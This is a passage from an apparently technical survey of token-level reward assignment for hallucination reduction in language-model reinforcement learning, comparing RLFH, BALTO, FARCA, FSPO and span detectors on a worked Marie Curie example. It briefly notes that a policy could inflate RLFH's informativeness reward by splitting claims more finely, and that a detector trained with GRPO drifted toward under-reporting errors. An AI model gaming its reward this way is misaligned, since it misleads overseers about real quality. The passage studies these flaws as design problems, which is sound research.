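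On this benchmark, applying each verdict to all of its claim's tokens even did worse than ordinary GRPO, which doesn't trace verdicts to claims. GRPO gave every token in a response the same reward, the share of correct claims, and reached 91.7% faithfulness and a Q-Score of 46.9%.

Placement may not explain the whole gap. If BALTO still balanced penalties with rewards, penalizing more tokens also increased the rewards for true claims, so the experiment changed the strength of the signal as well as its position. FinLLM-Eval also favours narrow penalties, because many errors in financial answers are single figures. The same evaluator model supplied the training signal and graded the results.

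### How accurately the evaluator finds the error

Human annotators checked the evaluator's work on 90 samples, 30 each from the benchmarks FinLLM-Eval, ConFiQA and RAGTruth. Of the tokens the evaluator marked, 94.6% were part of an error (precision), and it marked 89.8% of all erroneous tokens (recall).

These figures cover only the false claims that the evaluator correctly identified. In the same study, 18.7% of the claims it called false were actually supported. Any words it marked in those claims were correct, but the 94.6% figure doesn't include them. If the marked pieces were equally long in both groups, about 77% of all penalized tokens would be wrong (0.813 × 0.946).

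Li and colleagues don't report how well human annotators agreed on the boundaries of an error. Boundaries may be clearer in these data than in Wu and colleagues' study, since a wrong percentage has an obvious beginning and end.

### Claims with no single wrong word

Claim D can be corrected in more than one way. Changing "1912" to "1911" makes it true, but so does changing "Marie Curie" to "Victor Grignard", who shared the Chemistry prize in 1912. The prompt asked for a biography of Curie, so the year is clearly the mistake. If the claim appeared in a list of laureates by year, the name would be the mistake.

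Context does not always show which token is wrong. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" becomes true if "Chemistry" changes to "Physics" or if "1903" changes to "1911". Both corrected sentences would fit in her biography, and each changes only one word, so asking for the smallest error doesn't help either.

Wrong relations cause a similar problem. In "Marie Curie was the daughter of Pierre Curie", both people are real and belong in the biography. Most readers would correct the sentence by changing "daughter" to "wife", but changing "Marie" to "Irène", the name of the couple's elder daughter, also makes it true. "Marie" and "daughter" are each wrong only in combination with the rest of the sentence.

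An evaluator could follow a fixed order of preference when choosing which tokens to mark. Li and colleagues wrote such an order for correcting responses to create training data for their comparison methods. The model should first try to replace a wrong number, then replace a wrong entity, then reword the sentence, and delete the sentence only as a last resort. Their prompt for locating errors has no such order, so the evaluator could mark "Chemistry" in one rollout and "1903" in another that makes the same mistake.

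Another option would be to follow the order of generation and penalize the token that ruled out a true continuation. After "Marie Curie was the daughter of", the model could still have named her father, so this rule would select "Pierre", not "daughter". The rule suits policy updates, which change a token's probability given the words before it. None of the four methods uses it.

Some false claims cannot be corrected by replacing a word. For example, a biography might say that Curie kept bees when the reference documents never mention bees. BALTO's evaluator labels such claims as fabrications rather than conflicts with the source. Penalizing the whole claim is reasonable in these cases because all of it is unsupported.

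### Detectors that label tokens or spans directly

A detector can also mark suspect words without first extracting claims. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a method for training small models to score each token from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be an error. GPT-4o-mini wrote the main training set of about 49,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Four other language models marked the errors, and each token's target score is a weighted average of their marks. The weights, fitted on a small validation set, favoured o4-mini, the strongest of the four.

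Building this training set required aligning the marked passages with the solution, because the four models often altered the text they were supposed to copy. On average, 64.25% of the passages matched the solution exactly. After up to three rounds of repair by another model call, 98.10% did. The trained detector doesn't require alignment because it outputs one score per token.

Min, Pang and colleagues measured accuracy with token-level F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, against labels from GPT-5 and o3. On faulty solutions from four mathematics benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter detector scored 63.6 to 68.9. The 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 61.4 to 65.0, ahead of QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, which scored 50.6 to 56.2. In 87% to 90% of random pairs of one erroneous and one correct token, the larger detector gave the erroneous token the higher score.

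The same study also tested process reward models, which rate each step of a solution. The researchers copied each step's rating to all of its tokens. With this method, a model with 72 billion parameters reached an F1 of 34.6 on the benchmark Math-500, against 64.6 for TokenHD. The reference labels mark short passages, so any method that flags whole steps must lose precision, but the result still shows how poorly a step's rating locates the error within it.

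Locating errors more precisely did not always help much. Min, Pang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to correct its own wrong solutions in up to three attempts. It succeeded in 16.9% of cases without hints, 19.1% with the suspect paragraphs marked and 19.9% with TokenHD's marks. Marks based on the reference labels raised the rate only to 20.3%. A model that rewrites a solution can look for the mistake within a marked paragraph, whereas a policy update penalizes every marked token.

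*Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector, RL4HS, that reasons about a response in words and then lists the unsupported passages. Reinforcement learning is used to train the detector, not the model that writes the responses, and the reward is the F1 overlap with passages marked by people. The data come from RAGTruth, which covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 58.3, compared with 55.4 for the same base model fine-tuned on the marked passages without reasoning, 51.2 for o3 and 42.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 found 71.2% of the hallucinated text, but only 30.0% of what it marked was hallucinated, so penalties based on its marks would fall mostly on supported words.

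The detector earned the full reward on an error-free response just by returning an empty list, but on a faulty response it had to identify the exact passages that were wrong. Ordinary GRPO therefore trained it to report too few errors. Su and colleagues halved the advantages on error-free examples, which raised the 7-billion-parameter version's average recall from 47.3% to 51.2%.

*CORTEX* (2026) detects errors in answers based on retrieved documents. It computes a score for each token from a language model's internal representations, then smooths the scores because people mark errors as continuous passages and neighbouring tokens tend to share a label. Smoothing may improve agreement with these annotations, but if the scores were used in training, it could spread a penalty from "1912" to the correct words beside it.

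These detectors avoid mistakes in claim extraction, but a low error score on "Warsaw" does not mean that a source supports Curie's birthplace. It may only mean that the detector found no sign of an error, and "the" will have a low score too. Without a list of true claims, a training method cannot tell supported facts from words that state no fact, so it cannot give the former +1 and the latter 0, as BALTO does. It also can't count claims, so if every marked token gets the same penalty, a wrong ten-word title gets a larger total penalty than a wrong year.

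The labels are also harder to check without an explicit claim. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, an article says that a restaurant offers catering, which isn't listed in the restaurant's business record. RL4HS correctly returns "catering services", but its reasoning treats the phrase as a possible typo or misinterpretation and doesn't identify which part of the record it compared. A second verifier could look up an explicit claim such as "the restaurant offers catering services" in the record.

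Detectors can also lose accuracy when the responses change. TokenHD's F1 on Math-500 fell from 64.6 to 41.4 when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the solutions instead of GPT-4o-mini. A policy's responses also change during reinforcement learning, so a detector's initial accuracy may not hold as training continues. Min, Pang and colleagues suggest that TokenHD could supply token-level rewards, but they did not train a policy with it.

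## When one token belongs to several claims

"Marie" and "Curie" are the subject of all four claims in the Curie sentence, three of which were judged true and one false. "Won the Nobel Prize" belongs to one true claim and one false claim. A policy update needs a single number for each token, so a training method has to combine the scores, and two reasonable rules for combining them can give the same token opposite signs.

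### Why claims share tokens

Most of the overlap comes from extraction, which repeats a sentence's subject in each claim even though it appears only once in the sentence. Alignment then traces every copy back to the same tokens. The same happens with verbs when a sentence contains a list. For example, "won the Nobel Prize" appears once in the response but applies to two prizes. Claims can also share their last words. "Marie Curie was born and died in Warsaw" contains a true claim about her birth and a false one about her death, which was in France, and both end in "Warsaw".

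One claim can contain another. From "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist", an extractor might return "Marie Curie was a physicist", "Marie Curie was Polish" and "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist", although the last repeats the other two. It might also return the same fact in two wordings. RLFH and FARCA prompt the extractor for atomic facts, but don't instruct it to leave out facts that another claim already covers.

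A claim can also depend on another claim being true. In the magazine example from Wen and colleagues' prompt, one sentence yields the claims that Arthur K. Watson founded the magazine and that he is a prominent publisher. In the reference text, the magazine's editor is a different man, T.S. Arthur. If the model made Watson up, one invented name produced two false claims, and a rule that adds up scores will penalize that name twice.

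Overlap causes a conflict only when a sentence mixes true and false claims, as ChatGPT's sentences often did in the FActScore study. In FARCA's pilot study, Xie and colleagues looked for true and false facts within the same rollout and the same reasoning step, and describe such mixing as common. Neither result shows how often a single token gets conflicting scores. For example, in "Curie was born in Warsaw, and Einstein was born in Berlin", the first claim is true and the second is false, but they share no tokens.

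### Four rules for combining scores

For a token t, let K(t) be the set of claims whose spans include t, let n be the number of claims in that set, and let s(c) be the score of claim c. The simplest rule adds the scores:

u(t) = Σ s(c), over the claims in K(t)

FARCA takes the mean instead:

u(t) = (1/n) × Σ s(c), over the claims in K(t)

BALTO labels tokens −1, +1 or 0, and −1 effectively takes precedence. A token in the erroneous part of a false claim gets −1, no matter how many true claims also contain it.

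RLFH puts each score on the last token of its claim, so most shared tokens receive nothing:

u(t) = Σ s(c), over the claims whose last token is t

The sum in the RLFH formula is an assumption, because Wen and colleagues give no rule for two claims that end on the same token. Adding the rewards would fit their training objective, which sums rewards over all positions. But a program that writes each reward into its position in turn would keep only the last reward for a shared token.

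Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 0.45 for a correct claim and −1.7 for a wrong one, before an adjustment for how informative the claim is. If one claim in "born and died in Warsaw" is correct and the other is wrong, adding the two rewards would give "Warsaw" −1.25. Overwriting the first reward with the second would give it −1.7 or +0.45, depending on which claim comes last. With these values, adding comes close to BALTO's precedence rule, since it takes four correct claims to outweigh one wrong one. With the values used for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.2 and −2.2, it would take twelve.

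With the whole spans from subsequence matching, the rules give the Curie sentence these scores:

| Tokens | Claims | Sum | Mean | Precedence, whole false claim | Precedence, erroneous part only | End of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie (1–2) | A, B, C, D | +2 | +0.5 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| born (3) | A, B | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| in Warsaw (4–5) | A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 on "Warsaw" |
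| in 1867 (6–7) | B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 on "1867" |
| won the Nobel Prize (8–11) | C, D | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| in Physics in 1903 (12–15) | C | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 on "1903" |
| and (16) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in Chemistry in (17–19) | D | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1912 (20) | D | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the whole of a false claim counts as wrong, precedence penalizes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize", which is true. The penalty on "won" could do the most harm. After "born in Warsaw in 1867", the model could have continued with Curie's studies or her marriage, so penalizing "won" makes the model less likely to mention either prize. The sum and the mean both give the phrase a score of 0 because the two verdicts cancel.

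When BALTO isolates the error, both phrases count as true and only "1912" is negative. The combination rule then matters much less, because a false claim no longer affects the correct words in it. A conflict remains only if the same token is right in one claim and wrong in another. In "born and died in Warsaw", the evaluator might mark "Warsaw" as the error in the claim about Curie's death. Precedence would then penalize her correct birthplace. No other city would make both claims true, so lowering the probability of "Warsaw" would only shift probability to other wrong answers. The sum and the mean would both give "Warsaw" 0.

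FARCA's calculation differs from the table in two ways. A token that belongs to no claim, such as "and", keeps the advantage of the whole rollout instead of getting 0. FARCA also averages advantages that already blend each claim's score with the rollout's advantage, rather than the raw scores. As a result, a verdict rated unreliable still counts in the average, where it contributes roughly the rollout's advantage. Suppose that the rollout's advantage is −1 and a token belongs to two true claims, one with a verdict rated almost fully reliable and one with a verdict rated hardly reliable at all. The first claim contributes about +1 and the second about −1, so the token gets roughly 0, even though both verdicts were "supported".

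### Spans that hardly overlap

FARCA uses minimal source spans, which remove much of the overlap before averaging. For example, its prompt includes a sentence that describes Curie as "a famous chemist, physicist, and writer". The span for the claim that she was a chemist is the whole opening of the sentence, while the spans for the physicist and writer claims are one word each.

The opening therefore belongs only to the first claim. If the sentence called Curie "a famous painter, physicist, and writer", the penalty for "painter" would also apply to "Marie Curie was a famous", and the two true claims could not offset it. If "painter" came last, the same opening would get a positive score. The mean rule would have given the opening the same score in both sentences if every claim had kept its subject.

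With the minimal spans for the Curie sentence, no token belongs to two claims, so the mean rule has nothing to average. Tokens 1 to 15 get +1 and "in Chemistry in 1912" gets −1. Xie and colleagues don't report how many tokens belonged to several claims during training, so it is unclear how much the averaging contributes to FARCA's results.

The FARCA paper reports a "mixed-sentence separation" of 45.9% as evidence that true and false claims in the same sentence receive clearly different advantages. It describes the values as normalized but doesn't define the measure further. The measure could be the gap between the advantages of true and false claims, divided by the largest gap the method allows. FARCA gives the claim score an average weight of 0.512 in its blend, so on this definition a sentence would score about 51% if its verdicts were certain and its claims shared no tokens. A value of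 45.9% would then mean that overlap reduces the separation only slightly. Other definitions are possible, and without the formula the number can't be compared with results from another method.

Xie and colleagues tested complete overlap between claims by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a version of FARCA that gives every token in a sentence the average score of all the sentence's claims. With raw claim scores, all twenty tokens of the Curie sentence would get +0.5, including "1912". The model averaged 24.40 on four hallucination benchmarks, compared with 25.36 when trained with the full version of FARCA. Both versions use the mean rule, so the small drop comes from the spans.

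### Four properties to test

The papers on RLFH, BALTO and FARCA don't compare their rules for shared tokens with one another. Four properties seem desirable in such a rule:

- Listing a claim twice changes nothing.
- Splitting a claim into smaller ones with the same verdict changes nothing.
- The token scores add up to the claim scores, so a long claim doesn't count for more than a short one.
- One mistaken verdict doesn't overturn several correct verdicts on the same token.

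No rule has all four:

| Rule | Duplicate | Finer split | Total for the Curie sentence (claim scores: +2) | One mistaken verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | changes scores | changes scores | +10 | outvoted |
| Mean | changes shared tokens | changes shared tokens | +6 | outvoted |
| Precedence, whole false claim | no change | no change | −1 | decides the score |
| Precedence, erroneous part only | no change if the marked words agree | no change | +14 | affects the marked words |
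| End of claim | depends on how scores combine | changes scores | +2 | affects one token |

Suppose the extractor lists claim D twice. With the sum, "1912" goes from −1 to −2 and "won the Nobel Prize" from 0 to −1. The mean keeps "1912" at −1 but lowers "won the Nobel Prize" from 0 to −1/3, because two of its three claims are now false. Precedence depends only on whether a false claim exists, so a second copy makes no difference unless the evaluator marks different words in each copy. For "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903", it might mark "Chemistry" in one copy and "1903" in the other, and both words would then get −1. In RLFH, two copies with the same ending produce the collision that Wen and colleagues leave open.

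An extractor could split claim C into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in 1903", which are both true. "Won the Nobel Prize" then belongs to two true claims and one false one, so the sum of its scores rises from 0 to +1 and their mean rises to +1/3. End-of-claim placement now rewards both "Physics" and "1903", which doubles the reward for the same information. Precedence gives the same result as before because the two new spans together cover the same tokens as the old one.

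The property is desirable only if the verdict stays the same. Splitting claim D yields "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", which is true, and "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in 1912", which is false. The score for "Chemistry" then changes from −1 to +1 under the sum, the mean or precedence. This change is correct because the split separates the right field from the wrong year.

The four claim scores add up to +2. The sum rule counts each claim's score once for every token in the claim, so claims C and D, with ten tokens each, count twice as much as A and B, with five each. Precedence with whole claims gives the sentence a total of −1, even though three of its four claims are true. Precedence with erroneous parts only gives fifteen tokens +1 and one token −1, although BALTO later rescales the positive scores. Placing each score at the end of its claim keeps the total at +2, as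 long as scores that land on the same token are added.

**Mistaken verdicts.** Suppose the response gives the correct year, 1911, so all four claims are true, but the verifier wrongly rejects claim B. The sum for "Marie Curie" falls from +4 to +2 and the mean from +1 to +0.5. Precedence with whole claims turns +1 into −1, despite three correct verdicts. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, a token in four true claims has a 19% chance of a penalty under this rule (1 − 0.95⁴), compared with 5% for a token in only one. No rule can prevent a penalty on "1867", because B is the only claim that contains it.

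Li and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect BALTO on FinLLM-Eval. Relabelling a random 20% of the faithful tokens as hallucinated lowered the Q-Score from 53.6% to 33.2%. Dropping 20% of the hallucinated labels lowered it only to 48.7%. This suggests that it is risky to use a rule that can turn one mistaken verdict into penalties on many correct words.

The two tests didn't involve equal numbers of tokens, though, because hallucinated tokens are rare on this benchmark. If faithful factual tokens made up half of a response, 20% of them would be 10% of all tokens, several times the share that was actually hallucinated. The label errors in the tests were also random, whereas precedence would concentrate errors on names and verbs that many claims share.

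Two of the properties contradict each other. One requires the token scores to add up to the total of the claim scores, and the other requires duplicate claims to leave every token score unchanged. When the extractor lists claim D twice, the total is +1 instead of +2, so at least one token score has to change, which violates the second property. The same problem arises when one true claim is split into two true claims. A method can satisfy both properties only if it stops treating each item on the extractor's list as a separate unit of credit.

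### Dividing a score by length

Dividing a claim's score by the number of tokens in its span fixes the total:

u(t) = Σ s(c) / |T(c)|, over the claims in K(t)

Here |T(c)| is the length of the span. Each of the five tokens in claims A and B gets +0.2 per claim, each of the ten in claim C gets +0.1, and each token in claim D gets −0.1. The totals now match, at +2. But "1912" gets only −0.1 overall, while "Marie" and "Curie" get +0.4 each, so the largest scores go to the words that were easiest to predict. With FARCA's four-token span for claim D, "1912" would get −0.25, and if the span contained only "1912", it would get the full −1.

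Dividing by length also gives short claims more weight on shared tokens. A mistaken rejection of a five-token claim would cancel two correct verdicts on ten-token claims. Duplicate claims still count twice because each copy contributes its full score.

### Splitting credit by contribution

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, handles duplicates differently. If we add the claims to an empty list one at a time, a claim's share is how much it changes the list's value, averaged over every possible order.

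This applies to claims if the value of a list of claims is the total score of the distinct facts in it. If the extractor returns claim D twice, whichever copy comes first changes the value by −1, and the other adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half the orders, so each gets −0.5. Adding these shares token by token gives "1912" −1 and "won the Nobel Prize" 0, the same as without the duplicate. If the method also divides each share by the length of its span, the token scores add up to the value of the whole list. This avoids the contradiction because the total no longer counts the same fact twice.

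Nested claims work in a similar way. Suppose "Marie Curie was a physicist" contains one true fact and "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist" contains two. The shorter claim adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.5. The longer claim adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which averages to 1.5. The two scores sum to 2, the number of distinct facts.

In general, the calculation needs a value for every possible subset of claims, which means 16 subsets for four claims and more than a million for twenty, and it would have to be repeated for each rollout. Averaging over 50 random orders of twenty claims would take at most 1,000 evaluations per rollout but would add some noise. The simple value used here makes both methods unnecessary, because each fact's score is always split equally among the claims that state it. The hard part is deciding which claims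 state the same fact.

The same method could divide one claim's score among its words. Claim D has four phrases: "Marie Curie", "won the Nobel Prize", "in Chemistry" and "in 1912". Leaving out a phrase means replacing it with something vague, such as "someone" or "in some year". "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in some field in 1912" is still false, so "in Chemistry" gets 0. Making any of the other phrases vague produces a true statement, so those three get −1/3 each.

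This assigns no blame to "Chemistry" and doesn't need an evaluator to locate the error, but it blames Curie's name as much as the year because it doesn't account for the prompt's request for her biography. If the calculation keeps her name fixed, the prize and the year get −1/2 each, which is still less precise than BALTO's evaluator. Four phrases require 16 versions of the claim, each with its own verdict. Treating the ten tokens of claim D separately would require 1,024 versions, many of them hard to read.

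### Removing redundant claims

Removing duplicate claims from the list takes less compute. A language model could check each pair of claims in both directions, and if each claim follows from the other, one can be removed. Four claims would need twelve checks. RLFH and FARCA extract claims sentence by sentence, so comparing only claims from the same sentence would keep the number of pairs small. A fact repeated in a later sentence would still count twice, but perhaps it should, since the model generated those words twice.

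Claims can be nested, as when "Curie was a Polish physicist" implies "Curie was a physicist". When both claims are true, dropping the weaker, implied claim only removes an extra vote for the words they share. When the stronger claim is false, the weaker one can help locate the error. Suppose an extractor returns "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry", which is true, alongside claim D, which is false. "Chemistry" belongs to both claims but "1912" only to D, so the year is the most likely error. Programmers find bugs in a similar way, by comparing the lines of code that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones. Removing weaker claims before verification would lose this information, so a system should remove them only afterward.

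RLFH, BALTO and FARCA have no step that merges overlapping claims, and redundant claims can affect the reward for the whole response as well as the tokens they share. FARCA's reward for a whole rollout includes an average over all the rollout's claims. Ignoring the reliability weights, the extra true claim about a Chemistry prize would raise both this average and the FActScore for the Curie sentence from 0.5 to 0.6. The response would then score higher relative to the other rollouts for the same prompt.

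RLFH also rewards each sentence for being informative, using a logarithm of the combined ratings of its claims. Because of the logarithm, each additional claim adds less to the reward, but it still adds something. With Wen and colleagues' settings for Qwen2.5-7B, four claims rated 3 out of 5 earn the sentence about 1.66, and a fifth, redundant claim with the same rating raises this to 1.87. Because the policy extracts the claims itself, how it splits sentences can change during training. If it starts to split them more finely, the reward goes up even for responses that contain no new information.

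## Turning token scores into a policy update

After alignment, selection and combination, the Curie sentence has scores at some or all of its twenty token positions. To update the policy, the trainer needs an advantage at each position. RLFH treats the scores as rewards and uses PPO to compute the advantages. FSPO, FARCA and BALTO set the advantages directly, which removes the need for a value network but requires choosing how much to penalize false claims and reward true ones.

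All four methods then make the same kind of update. For a token with advantage A, the trainer tries to increase

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled the rollout, and clip holds ρ between the two limits. On the first step ρ is 1, and the update matches the earlier calculation for "1912". Trainers often take several steps on the same rollouts, and clipping keeps these steps from changing a token's probability too much. Li and Ng set ε to 0.2, so a negative advantage can lower the probability of "1912" from 0.30 to 0.24 but no further. Li and colleagues use 0.2 downwards and 0.28 upwards, which would let the probability of a rewarded "1911" rise from 0.50 to 0.64.

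### Rewards for truth and information in RLFH

In RLFH, the policy gives each claim a verdict and a rating from 1 to 5 for how informative it is. The truthfulness reward multiplies the two:

r = α × f(verdict) × |g(rating)|

Wen and colleagues set α to 1 and chose the values of f and g by hand. For Qwen2.5-7B they are:

- f is 0.45 for a correct claim, 0.35 for a correct claim with a hedge such as "possibly", −1.0 for a claim that the evidence doesn't settle, −1.5 for a hedged wrong claim and −1.7 for a wrong one.
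- g is 1.25 for a rating of 5, then 1.0, 0.75 and 0.1, and −0.2 for a rating of 1.

Multiplying by g increases the penalty for an error in an important claim, since such an error can lead the model to make more errors. The absolute value keeps the sign of the verdict. Without it, a wrong and useless claim would receive a score of −1.7 × −0.2 = +0.34. With these values, it also has the odd effect of giving a useless claim a weight of 0.2, twice that of a claim rated 2.

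A policy could avoid all penalties by refusing to answer, so each sentence also earns an informativeness reward:

r = β × log( μ + max(ε, Σ g(rating)) )

The sum runs over the claims in the sentence, with β = 1.2, μ = 1 and ε = −0.9. This ε is unrelated to the clipping range. The Curie sentence has four claims, each rated 3, so it gets 1.2 × log 4, the 1.66 mentioned earlier. A sentence whose only claim is useless gets −0.27, and ε limits the penalty to −2.76 no matter how many useless claims the sentence contains.

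Wen and colleagues place this reward at the end of the sentence, as they do with the truthfulness reward. The Curie sentence ends with the wrong year, "1912", which gets −1.28 for the false claim and +1.66 for the sentence's information, a total of +0.39. Whether training makes "1912" more likely depends on what PPO subtracts from that total.

### How PPO passes rewards back

PPO credits a token with the rewards at its own position and at all later ones. In a simplified example, each claim's reward falls on its last token, with +1 on "Warsaw" (token 5), "1867" (7) and "1903" (15), and −1 on "1912" (20). Without a discount, the rewards sum to +2 for tokens 1 to 5, +1 for tokens 6 and 7, 0 for tokens 8 to 15 and −1 for tokens 16 to 20.

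A discount γ below 1 multiplies a reward by γ for each token between it and the token receiving credit. This limits how far a reward reaches:

| Token | Reward here | Future rewards, γ = 1 | Future rewards, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie (1) | 0 | +2 | +1.28 |
| Warsaw (5) | +1 | +2 | +1.95 |
| 1867 (7) | +1 | +1 | +1.18 |
| won (8) | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 1903 (15) | +1 | 0 | +0.41 |
| and (16) | 0 | −1 | −0.66 |
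| 1912 (20) | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |

Without a discount, the correct year "1903" gets 0 because the mistake about Chemistry comes after it. "Warsaw" gets +2, but only half of that comes from the claim about her birthplace. If the model had mentioned the Chemistry prize first, the penalty would not have reached the Physics prize.

The value network corrects for much of this, because PPO compares the actual return with the network's estimate. At position 20, the policy gave "1911" a probability of 0.5 and wrong years a combined probability of 0.5, so an accurate estimate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The advantage of "1912" is then −1 − 0 = −1, and the advantage of "1911" would have been +1.

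The same subtraction solves the problem with RLFH's actual rewards. The sentence earns 1.66 for information with either year, if the policy rates both versions equally. In total, "1911" would earn 2.00 and "1912" earns 0.39, so the estimate before the year is about 1.20. The advantage of "1912" is therefore −0.81, even though its reward is positive.

For earlier tokens, PPO can judge a token by how much the estimate changes when the model generates it. *SeeUPO* (2026), which analyses several training algorithms, writes this change as

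δₜ = rₜ + γ V(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the estimate before the token and V(next) is the estimate after it. Suppose the policy was certain to get the three true claims right, so that only the last year was in doubt. The "in" at position 19 then leaves the estimate at 0, and its δ is 0. "1903" earns +1, but the estimate already included that reward, so its δ is also 0. Only "1912" has a δ of −1.

If the value network were always accurate, PPO could use δ alone as the advantage. In practice, trainers use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up later changes with decreasing weights:

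Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

GAE uses only the change at the token itself when λ = 0, and all the future rewards minus the estimate when λ = 1. Wen and colleagues use λ = 0.95. With that value and no discount, "1912" gets −1, the "in" before it −0.95, "and" −0.81, and "won", twelve tokens before "1912", −0.54. The penalties on the correct words are noise that averages to zero over many rollouts, because the same words get equally large rewards in the half of rollouts that continue with "1911".

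An inaccurate value network causes a more persistent problem. If it estimates 0 before the "in" at position 19 but −0.4 after it, the "in" has a δ of −0.4 and "1912" only −0.6, so part of the penalty moves from the year to the preposition. *SeeUPO* proves that the bias of GAE is at most (1 + γ − 2γλ) / (1 − γλ) times the largest error in the value estimates. For γ = 0.99, that factor is 1.99 with λ = 0 and 1.83 with λ = 0.95, and it approaches 1 as λ approaches 1. A higher λ relies less on the estimates but adds more noise from the tokens the model generates later.

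λ also limits how far a reward travels. As *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) points out for long chains of reasoning, a reward on the last token reaches an earlier token with a weight of λ raised to the distance between them. With λ = 0.95, half is left after about fourteen tokens and 0.6% after a hundred. If a 400-token biography had one reward at the end, its opening words would get almost none of it directly. Rewards at claim ends are much closer to the words they judge, which is a practical reason to place them there under PPO.

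The value estimates can carry information about later rewards over longer distances, but only if the value network has learned it. The same decay weakens the network's training targets when λ is below 1, so *What's Behind PPO's Collapse* uses λ = 1 to train the value network and 0.95 to update the policy. *VAPO* (2025) does the same. Wen and colleagues list a single λ of 0.95. Because their rewards are dense, using separate values probably matters less than it does in mathematics, where often only the final answer is rewarded.

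### Reversing the rollout's advantage

FSPO starts from the GRPO advantage A of the whole rollout. Li and Ng base it on a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer plus the average of the sentence verdicts, which are +1, 0 or −1. They then adjust A for each sentence:

- If A and the verdict have the same sign, the sentence's tokens keep A.
- If the signs conflict, the tokens get −A.
- If A or the verdict is 0, the tokens keep A.

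Suppose a response consists of the Curie sentence, which the source contradicts, and "She later worked in Paris", which the source supports. With A = −0.5, the Curie sentence keeps −0.5 and the sentence about Paris changes to +0.5. With A = +0.5, the Curie sentence changes to −0.5 and the other keeps +0.5. The result is the same in both cases because, for any sentence with a clear verdict, the rule amounts to

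verdict × |A|

The verdict on a sentence determines whether its tokens are rewarded or penalized, and the size of the update depends on how far the rollout's score is from the group's average. A false sentence therefore gets a very small penalty in a rollout close to the average and none in a rollout exactly at it. The same sentence gets a large penalty in the group's worst rollout, which may have scored badly because its final answer was wrong. Li and colleagues object to this dependence because noise in the score of the whole response affects the weight on each token.

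A neutral sentence keeps A, so an aside such as "Wait" gains probability in good rollouts and loses it in bad ones.

### Blending the verdict with the rollout's advantage

Xie and colleagues also use |A| for the size, but FARCA works with claims instead of sentences and reverses the advantage only partly. For a claim with signed score r, the blended advantage is

(1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is FARCA's rating of how reliable the verdict is. When w = 0, the claim keeps the rollout's advantage. When w = 1 and the score is +1 or −1, the formula becomes FSPO's rule applied to a single claim.

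Suppose the Curie sentence has A = −0.5 and every verdict has w = 0.8. Each true claim gets

0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.1 + 0.4 = +0.3

and the false claim gets

0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5

FARCA then averages these values on shared tokens. With the whole spans from subsequence matching, "Marie" and "Curie" get (3 × 0.3 − 0.5) / 4 = +0.1. "Won the Nobel Prize" gets (0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.1, although the raw claim scores for that phrase cancelled to 0, because each claim's advantage still includes a share of A. In a rollout with A = +0.5, true claims get +0.5 and the false one gets −0.3, so the same phrase gets +0.1.

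A low w protects against mistaken verdicts, but it also prevents some correct verdicts from changing the direction of the update. For a fully supported claim in a rollout with a negative advantage, the update changes sign only if w is above 0.5. If the verifier's signed score is 0.5, w has to be above 0.67.

During training, the blend reversed the direction of 10.7% of the spans covered by claims, while 49.6% kept their direction, 39.5% kept it with a different size, and 0.2% ended up neutral. Xie and colleagues measured this before averaging over shared tokens, so the percentage of tokens with a reversed advantage may differ. The figures also don't show how often a reversal was needed. If rollouts with good answers mostly contained true claims, there would have been few conflicts to correct.

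For these conflicts, Xie and colleagues report average correction strengths of 77.1% for contradicted claims in good rollouts and 75.6% for supported claims in bad ones. They take this as evidence that FARCA reliably reverses such advantages, but they don't define correction strength. If 100% means a change from A to −A, the sign changes at 50%, and both averages are well past that. If 100% means a change as large as |A|, corrections of this strength would shrink the advantages without reversing them.

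FARCA extracts claims only from the model's reasoning, so the words of its final answer belong to no claim and keep A.

### Balancing penalties and rewards within a response

BALTO doesn't use the rollout's advantage at all. Let N− be the number of tokens labelled as false and N+ the number in true claims. Li and colleagues assign

- −1 to each false token
- N− / N+ to each token in a true claim
- 0 to all other tokens

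The penalties add up to −N− and the rewards to N+ × N− / N+ = N−, so the total is zero. The Curie sentence has one false token, "1912", and fifteen tokens in true claims. "1912" gets −1, tokens 1 to 15 get 1/15 each, or about 0.07, and the tokens in "and in Chemistry in" each get 0.

The table compares the methods for a rollout with A = −0.5. FARCA's column uses w = 0.8 and the longer spans.

| Tokens | Broadcasting | FSPO | FARCA | BALTO |
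|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.07 |
| born in Warsaw in 1867 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.07 |
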